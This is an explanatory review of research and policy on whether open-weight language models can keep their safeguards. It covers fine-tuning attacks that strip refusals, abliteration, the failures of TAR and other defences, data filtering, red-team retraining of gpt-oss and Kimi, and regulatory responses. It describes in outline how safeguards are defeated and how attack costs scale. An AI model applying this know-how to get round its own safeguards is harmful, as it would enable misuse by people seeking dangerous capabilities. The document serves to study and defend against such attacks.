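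Results also changed with the training software, small adjustments to the training settings, and even the format of the test questions. One TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions in their standard format, but more than 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and took the answer from its full reply. They had not retrained the model, so the safeguard had not removed the knowledge. Tamirisa's team had meanwhile found biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, and released a corrected model.

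The corrected model had other problems. It often produced nonsense in answer to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Its MMLU score was 55.0%, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model, but on grade-school mathematics, where it had to write out its working, its score fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. It also followed harmful instructions more often in general, and on one set its rate of harmful answers rose from 4.3% to 18.8%, perhaps because the new training had partly overwritten the old refusals.

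Qi, Wei and colleagues suspect that when TAR worked, it did so by making the first steps of an attacker's training unstable. If so, it had a similar weakness to the one Tamirisa's team had noticed in the earlier method, and an attacker could defeat it by keeping the training stable. In the revised TAR paper, Tamirisa's team thanks several of these critics, claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands, and acknowledges that the defence is less reliable against adapters.

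### Evaluations in 2026

Hossain and colleagues ran the broadest test since then. They built seven defences, including TAR, into each of three models with 8 billion parameters, and attacked these models in the same way as the 21 models in their main experiment. None of the defences withstood the attacks.

Four of the seven safeguards made almost no difference to how harmful the Llama chat model and Qwen3 became when attacked. Two others reduced the Llama models' scores on a harder version of MMLU to 7–9%, about the level of guessing, and the attacked models still gave harmful answers. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. The team also tested the protected model released by TAR's developers. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any attack it scored about 18% on the ability test, compared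 with 45% for the undefended model.

Some defences worked against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful and training lasted at most 64 steps. With carefully chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut one model's harm score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and worries about a few harmful examples hidden in a customer's data. It doesn't help with a downloaded model, because the person who downloaded it decides what to train it on.

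Two other 2026 projects criticise how researchers measure tamper resistance. Most studies test a model only before and after an attack, so they can't show whether a safeguard failed at once or near the end. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout the training run and combines them in a single score. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the more basic objection that someone running a model at home may not need to train it, because changing the prompt or the model's internal activity takes fewer resources. A model could resist every fine-tuning attack and still fail against abliteration, which involves no training.

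### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The defences described so far all start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues, at the nonprofit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, one on all the text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed.

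Their filter first searches each document for terms on a list that a language model compiled from biology papers. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, which decides whether to keep them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed terms, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text used in a final training stage.

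The team tested the filtered models on WMDP's biology questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they removed the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a harder test, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, and their scores on unrelated subjects and common sense did not drop.

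The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, both with adapters and with full-parameter training. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after training had survived, and it seems to be the best result so far. (Hossain's team didn't test filtered models.) Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, another method, which disrupts a trained model's processing of dangerous text.

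Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can make a model use knowledge it already has, but if a subject was filtered out of the pretraining data, an attacker has to train the model on that subject.

The team documented clear gaps in the protection. When a question came with a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models answered well, so someone could supply the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool. Adding circuit breaking closed this gap, but no defence survived when the researchers combined the passage with fine-tuning. How much this matters is debatable. O'Brien's team point out that a person who can find the right passage could just read it. But a capable model might still help that person understand and apply it.

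Filtering also seems to work only for removing knowledge. Other groups had removed toxic text from training data and found that this sometimes made models easier to jailbreak. O'Brien's team tested some of these models and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas rudeness or a willingness to obey doesn't depend on any particular fact. If they are right, filtering could not have preserved most of Llama 2-Chat's refusals, since a model needs no special knowledge to write, for example, a threatening message.

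The team also trained some models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the right answers harder to learn. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

The experiment was also small by current standards. The models were not chatbots, were less capable than other open-weight models of their size, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model that people would want to misuse.

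### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Filtering is easiest when a subject is useful only to people who want to do harm, but few subjects are. One WMDP question is about which viral vectors transfer genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Gene therapy researchers are the people most likely to need the answer. Filtering out such material makes the model worse for them, but an attacker can build on it if it stays in.

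Using only the keyword stage of the two-stage filter takes less compute but seems to remove many acceptable documents. In the final training stage, the keyword list flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier judged only 4.96% worth removing, which means it found nearly half of the flagged documents acceptable. O'Brien's team expect better classifiers to reduce such errors. Developers would still have to decide whether to remove a paper that is useful for both vaccines and weapons, since removing it gives up both uses.

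O'Brien's team suggests that a company hosting its own model could train it without the sensitive material and still let trusted users connect the model to a database containing that material. With open weights, the developer can't choose who gets the database.

Computer security is probably harder to filter out of training data than biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to fix it or exploit it, and much of that skill is a good understanding of code. A model that programs well could still work out some attacks even if it had been trained on no text about them.

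### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried this on Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. The model is based on Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and received extensive further training. Baptista (2026) reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

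It had reason not to rely on refusals. When NIST and the UK AI Security Institute tested K3, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks.

Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released one 81%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model failed twice as often as the uncut one, but it kept more than four fifths of the improvement over its predecessor, K3, which had solved only 33.3%. This fits the view that hacking ability comes largely from general skill. The released model also scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

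Judged by Moonshot's stated aim, the cuts made a difference. K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model that scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, but would have been clearly ahead without the cuts.

But these scores don't measure tamper resistance, because they compare two models that nobody had attacked. Someone who holds the weights can train the model on the missing material, and the model already programs very well and probably inherited whatever K3 had learned about attacks. O'Brien's filtered models resisted tampering because they were never trained on the subject. K3.1 Pro already solves four fifths of the tasks, so an attacker would have much less to teach it.

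### How much retraining a safeguard should withstand

No safeguard can survive unlimited training, because an attacker with enough data and computing power could replace every weight, which amounts to building a new model. Tamirisa's team therefore excluded attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could make their own unrestricted model. Any claim of tamper resistance needs a limit of this kind, because otherwise developers and regulators cannot tell whether the claim has failed.

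Qi, Wei and colleagues compare evaluating these safeguards to rating a safe. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Because the rating specifies the attacker, the tools and the time, a buyer can decide whether the safe is secure enough for what they plan to keep in it. An equivalent rating for a model would specify which kinds of modification the developer tested and how many attempts, how much data and how much computing power the attacker had. Lermen's proposed guarantee against adapters up to a certain rank would have been such a rating, although an attacker could get around it with a higher-rank adapter.

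Researchers usually state the limit in training steps, which is convenient but says little about how hard an attack is. A rough formula for the attacker's cost is

$$\text{cost} \approx m\,n\,c + D$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts, $n$ the number of steps in each, $c$ the cost of one step and $D$ the cost of the training data. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* puts the computing cost of O'Brien's 10,000 steps at about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, a safeguard that lasts 500 steps costs an attacker $10 to outlast, and even 30 attempts cost only $300. As O'Brien's team concede, anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands.

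The data matters more. O'Brien's team attacked their own models with 24,453 specialist documents from the WMDP project, whose datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They think an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble a similar collection, and that truly dangerous material would be even harder to get. For refusals, $D$ is close to zero, because a language model can write the hundred examples. Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning would therefore mean much more for a filtered model than for one that merely refuses, though nobody has worked out how good an attacker's data must be.

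It is also unclear how this changes with model size. If the cost of a step grows in proportion to the number of parameters, 10,000 steps on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $29,000. But larger models learn most things faster, so such a model might learn the missing subject in far fewer steps, and the higher cost per step would then protect it less than the $29,000 figure suggests. According to the same forum post, no rigorous study has measured how the number of steps depends on model size, for filtering or for any other safeguard.

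## The argument over releasing model weights

Few people in this debate dispute that refusals are easy to remove from an open-weight model. The disagreement is over what developers should do about it. Yang and colleagues wanted weights to stay public and safeguards to improve. In October 2023, Lermen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Palisade Research, asked Meta to reconsider releasing its powerful models and wrote that they expected future releases to do more harm than good. They took a milder position in their revised paper of May 2024, where they acknowledged that public weights help research and that current models pose limited misuse risks, and urged developers to assess the risks from fine-tuning before deciding on a release.

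Put together, the two versions give this argument:

1. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its refusals cheaply.
2. A developer cannot take back a model once it has released the weights.
3. Future models will be able to help with much more serious harm.
4. So a developer should test the model with its refusals removed, and should restrict the release if that version is unsafe.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that withholding a model would prevent enough harm to justify what its users would lose. Much of the disagreement is about that assumption and how soon models will become dangerous.

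### Cheap removal and permanent release

The evidence that refusals can be removed cheaply has grown. Volkov removed them from Llama 3 70B for under $2.50, and even the $1,200 reported for GLM-5.3 in 2026 is within an individual's means. Removal is also fast. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) report in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* that people published "uncensored" versions of the smallest Llama 2 within two days of its release. According to Volkov, a good public version of Llama 3 70B without refusals took 20 days. Critics pointed out that Llama 2's base model never had refusals, but this makes an unrestricted model easier to get. Filtering the training data, the most promising defence, helps keep dangerous knowledge out of a model but does little to protect its refusals.

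Release is permanent in the sense that a developer cannot recall copies of the weights. NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes in its work on open weights that the French company Mistral released its Mixtral model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. Weights released under restrictions can also spread beyond the developer's control. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights soon leaked.

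The permanence of a release matters less if the model stops being dangerous as defences improve. Llama 2 is still on many hard drives, and few people worry about it now. But a release can't be undone, which favours waiting, since the developer can still release the model later. OpenAI took this approach with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest between February and November, and found no evidence of misuse along the way. The drawback of waiting is that researchers and small companies go without the model in the meantime.

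### Lambert's case for releasing the weights anyway

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepted the finding in October 2023 but still wanted Meta to publish its weights. He was answering Yang's team and Qi, Zeng and colleagues, not Palisade, but his reply is also relevant to Palisade's argument.

Lambert argued that a company serving a model to the public should be responsible for what it produces, but that Meta isn't responsible for a downloaded copy that someone else has retrained. Meta hasn't endorsed the altered model, and someone else has to supply the computers to run it and find people to use it. On this view, Meta's refusal training is for the benefit of its own products and its cloud partners. Lambert expected such training to remain removable, since it uses perhaps thousands of times less computing than pretraining. He thought the findings were a bigger problem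 for OpenAI, which remains responsible because its customers retrain and run models on its own servers.

This is a reasonable account of liability, but it barely addresses harm. The victim of a cyberattack is no better off because Meta wasn't to blame. Lambert makes a better point when he argues that what matters happens "downstream", where people run models and spread their output. Downstream controls offered little protection against misuse of the smallest Llama 2, which could run on a home computer. They may work better for today's largest open models, because a trillion-parameter model needs at least seven data-centre GPUs, which most people would have to rent. A cloud company could in principle detect what its customers are running if it checked.

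Lambert also wrote that people would lack the motivation to develop defences until they knew that specific capabilities were "an actual risk". Lambert's argument would be much weaker if a particular open model clearly helped people commit serious crimes, so the disagreement with Palisade was largely about how soon such a model would appear.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make that question answerable. Their paper has 25 authors, among them employees of Meta and Hugging Face, which both publish or host open models. They argue that the total harm people could do with an open model is the wrong thing to measure, since people could do some of it already. What matters is the marginal risk:

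$$M = R_{\text{with}} - R_{\text{without}}$$

Here $R_{\text{with}}$ is the risk to society once the model is public, and $R_{\text{without}}$ is the risk from everything else available, such as search engines, older software and closed models. If a model repeats instructions that are already on Wikipedia, the two risks are about equal and $M$ is close to zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

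To estimate $M$, they propose six steps. The table shows their own analysis of two kinds of misuse, as of early 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making sexual images of people without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Attackers, from lone hackers to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
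| Existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist |
| Existing defences | Layered security and payments for reporting flaws | Some platforms take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case involving an open model | Models tuned to depict a particular person, and real victims |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models | Hard, because image models run on a phone or laptop |
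| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

They concluded that the marginal risk was low in the first case and considerable in the second. They also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that all but one, a study of computer-generated child abuse images, left something out. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't establish by itself that open models increase the risk.

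By this standard, the October 2023 papers establish very little about marginal risk, because they measure whether a model complies, not how much risk its compliance adds. Kapoor and colleagues list *Shadow Alignment* among the examples of research that open weights made possible. They grant that users can fine-tune safeguards away, but they also count the experiment as a benefit of openness because outsiders found the weakness.

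Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks, so it can't settle whether to release a model, and that it covers only dangers someone has already thought of. It also doesn't decide who should bear the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to restrict open models only once someone has shown a significant marginal risk. The Palisade researchers want the developer to look for the risk first, because nobody can undo a mistaken release. Since the evidence on both sides is weak, the decision to release depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

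A further problem appears when many developers apply the test in turn. Suppose each compares its model with the best one already public. If $R_k$ is the risk after the $k$-th release, the marginal risks add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} (R_k - R_{k-1}) = R_n - R_0$$

If the risk starts at 20 on some scale, society can't tolerate more than 50, and each release adds 3, no single release looks alarming, but the tenth reaches the limit and the eleventh passes it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a paper by an OpenAI team on the company's own open model, raises this concern and recommends considering the absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

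### A biosecurity exercise with no internet-only group

Gopal and colleagues, at MIT and the nonprofit SecureBio, came closest in 2023 to testing what an unrestricted Llama 2 would add to a dangerous project. They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played an openly malicious character planning a biological attack and questioned two versions of the 70B model side by side. These were Meta's chat model and a community-made unrestricted version that the researchers had trained further on virology papers. Sessions lasted one to three hours, and the researchers scored the transcripts against a private checklist.

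The 17 participants were instructed to state their bad intentions so that Meta's model would nearly always refuse. It could then represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the altered version could represent that future model after someone had retrained it. Only 11 participants followed the instruction closely.

This design can show that retraining changes what a model will discuss, but not how much the model helped participants, because no group worked with the internet alone. Kapoor and colleagues criticise the study for this omission. The two models' contributions are also hard to separate, because participants could use an answer from either one to write their next question and could search the web throughout.

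Gopal and colleagues reply that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They think a model makes it quicker to understand a complicated subject and judge whether a plan is feasible. That's plausible, but testing whether a model is faster and easier to use than other sources requires a control group without the model, which their study lacked. In early 2024 the RAND Corporation and OpenAI each published a study that compared people using a language model and the internet with people using the internet alone. According to Kapoor and colleagues, neither study found that the models significantly increased access to the information an attacker would need.

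The revised 70B paper cites those two studies when it calls current misuse risks limited. It cites a paper by Gopal's team for the claim that future models could help make biological weapons, and that paper in turn cites the 70B study as evidence that safeguards are easy to remove. The evidence for future biological danger was weaker than the evidence about safeguards, because at the time it was an extrapolation from a model that often gave false information.

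Gopal and colleagues proposed liability instead of a ban. A developer that released weights, or let someone steal them, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold to which the model contributed. Liability would apply regardless of fault, as it does for the owner of a nuclear power plant. The developer would also have to carry insurance, with a premium that rose with the model's dangerous abilities. This would give developers a reason to pay for good testing. The proposal assumes that an insurer could price an event that has never happened, and that investigators could trace a disaster back to a model running on a private computer.

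### Closed models that customers can retrain

In the policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to restricting weights. They argue that a closed model has a similar risk profile to an open one if customers can fine-tune it, and that policymakers should therefore concentrate on how people use models rather than on whether the weights are public. Several of them were on the team that removed refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20.

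Their experiment supports the comparison for 2023, when OpenAI's screening missed all the harmful training examples. But a company that finds customers abusing its fine-tuning service can improve the screening, close accounts or withdraw the service, and it can do none of this for weights that people have already downloaded. Henderson and colleagues concede that closed models may become easier to protect, with some loss of privacy for customers. Their brief is a good reason to regulate fine-tuning services as well, but releasing weights is still different because it can't be undone.

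### How far open models are behind

In 2023, the claim that future models would be more dangerous was a forecast, and how much it mattered to the argument over open weights depended partly on how closely open models would follow the best closed ones. In October 2026, MIT Technology Review, as summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), reported that the top eight models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard were all closed, but that open models trailed by only a few months.

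If the same gap holds for dangerous abilities, anyone may be able to download a model with such an ability within months of the ability first appearing in a closed model. A general leaderboard is only a rough guide to danger, but there is more direct evidence in cybersecurity, where GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits nearly as often as a model that Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders.

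This considerably strengthens Palisade's forecast. It also weakens the conclusion Palisade drew from it, because if a developer withholds a model, a rival may release a comparable one within a few months. Even a delay of a few months can be valuable. In reaching their reassuring verdict on software flaws, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that advantage lasts roughly as long as open models lag behind closed ones. In that time a software company can fix many flaws, but a hospital running old equipment may fix none.

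Most of the leading open models are Chinese, so rules that bind only American developers would miss them. Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* treats their growing popularity as a sign that safeguards that depend on the developer have limits. The MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours caution, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Both companies have a lot of money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones. The same article quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers preventing a concentration of power the clearest argument for openness, a benefit that a calculation of marginal risk doesn't include.

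### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The recommendation to test a retrained version of a model before release is separate from any proposal to restrict release, and it is easier to accept. OpenAI tested a retrained version of gpt-oss before publishing the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues point out that earlier developers of open models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which doesn't show how a version retrained by an attacker would behave.

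They imagined an attacker with expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. This attacker could spend about as much on altering the larger model as OpenAI spent on the computing to train it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training that model took 2.1 million GPU hours, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

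The team first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. The retrained version beat the expert baseline of 20%. At finding errors in laboratory procedures, however, it scored below 42%, the median for a group of scientists with doctorates. On four outside tests it did about as well as OpenAI's closed model o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

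Retraining with 264 practice challenges made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Changes in its scores on the hardest set of challenges were within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, which require a long chain of steps, every version scored zero unless it received hints. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges.

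Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and training the model to use a web browser, so the cheap step that the 2023 teams demonstrated was a significant part of the attack. But the original model never refused any of the hacking test problems, so its limited ability was the only protection there.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues also judged the marginal risk small, since on most biology tests some existing open model scored about as well as gpt-oss. They didn't retrain those other models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they had little training data of some kinds and used simple software around the model, so a determined group might have got better results from it.

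OpenAI gave three outside reviewers an early draft, some unpublished details and an hour to ask questions. The reviewers made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the most urgent. This is better than no outside check, but the company still ran the test, interpreted it and made the decision.

The result also applies only to a model from August 2025 and is no reason to be reassured about the models of late 2026. OpenAI had already begun treating one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach that threshold if progress continued.

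### Whether other developers run the same test

Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the leading Chinese models of 2026, with and without its cuts to the training data. It did not publish any attempt to retrain the released model to recover the missing ability. The score without the cuts gives a rough idea of what a successful attacker might recover, but not of how much work that would take.

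The most prominent tests of GLM-5.3 with its safeguards bypassed came from Anthropic, a competitor, in late September. Z.AI had released the weights in August, so the tests could warn defenders but came too late to affect the decision to release. Z.AI had helped write a risk-management framework for open-weight models earlier in the year, so it was already familiar with the idea of assessing such models as an attacker would use them.

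These two cases don't rule out private testing. A developer that tests in private may well make a sound decision, but outsiders can't check the budget it assumed for an attacker, the tasks it chose or the threshold it set. OpenAI's experience with its reviewers suggests that such checks improve the work.

### What governments did

In an executive order of 30 October 2023, the US government asked the Commerce Department for a report on the risks and benefits of open weights. NTIA published that report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in 2024. In it, the agency accepts the first two steps of the Palisade argument. In a passage quoted by DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models*, it writes that adversaries can remove safeguards by fine-tuning and then freely distribute the model, which limits the value of such safeguards. It also notes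 that weights can't be recalled.

NTIA's *Policy Approaches* lists several restrictions the agency considered, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, and a licensing system to control who could fine-tune a model. NTIA recommended none of them for the time being. It based this decision on a marginal-risk analysis, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA's *FACT SHEET* (2024) calls for monitoring instead.

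Like Lambert, the agency agreed that the safeguards could be removed and still favoured release, but it was less confident than he was. In its *Public Safety* chapter, NTIA acknowledges that people know little about how well different safeguards work, and that the protections available to closed models might matter a great deal. Monitoring suits that uncertainty if someone acts when the evidence changes, but it is a weak plan if the evidence arrives only after a dangerous model is public.

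California came closer to making the Palisade recommendation law. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have applied to models that took a very large amount of computing and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to describe how they tested for risks from later modification, and to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its modified copies enabled a catastrophe. The shutdown requirement would have covered only copies under the developer's control, a practical concession to open weights.

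The bill would not have applied to the models in the 2023 studies. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the whole Llama 2 family cost about $6 million, well short of the bill's threshold, and gpt-oss would have fallen well short too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them. That objection applies equally to closed models, so the veto wasn't a judgement about removable safeguards.

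By 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by independent experts, treated it as established that retraining can remove a model's safeguards. That finding does not settle what a government should do about a particular model, which depends on what the model can do and what else is available.

### Influence and coincidence

Evidence supports only some of the links in a chain from the 2023 papers to the policy debate and then to OpenAI's tests. Gopal's team cites both the 70B study and *Shadow Alignment*. Kapoor's team cites *Shadow Alignment* and the paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The Stanford brief by Henderson and colleagues presents the Qi paper's results directly to policymakers.

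The evidence that the papers influenced government is much weaker. The White House issued its order less than four weeks after *Shadow Alignment* appeared, and an order of that length takes months to draft, so the October papers probably aren't the reason NTIA wrote a report. The report's statements about fine-tuning match the papers' findings, and its statement that people can also fine-tune closed models past their safeguards closely resembles the result on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But several groups had shown the same things by July 2024, so we can't tell from the resemblance which paper persuaded anyone. It is even harder to tell with the International AI Safety Report, which appeared after two more years of similar experiments. Bills don't normally cite research papers, so the text of SB 1047 can't show whether the papers influenced it.

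Wallace and colleagues cite *Shadow Alignment* as evidence that attackers can fine-tune away refusals, but cite neither of the Palisade papers. The citation shows that they knew of *Shadow Alignment*, but doesn't establish that it prompted their test. In October 2023, nearly two years before OpenAI published its results, Gade's team had proposed testing models with their refusals removed. But OpenAI was already making non-refusing versions of its closed models for its own safety evaluations, and could easily have come up with the idea independently.
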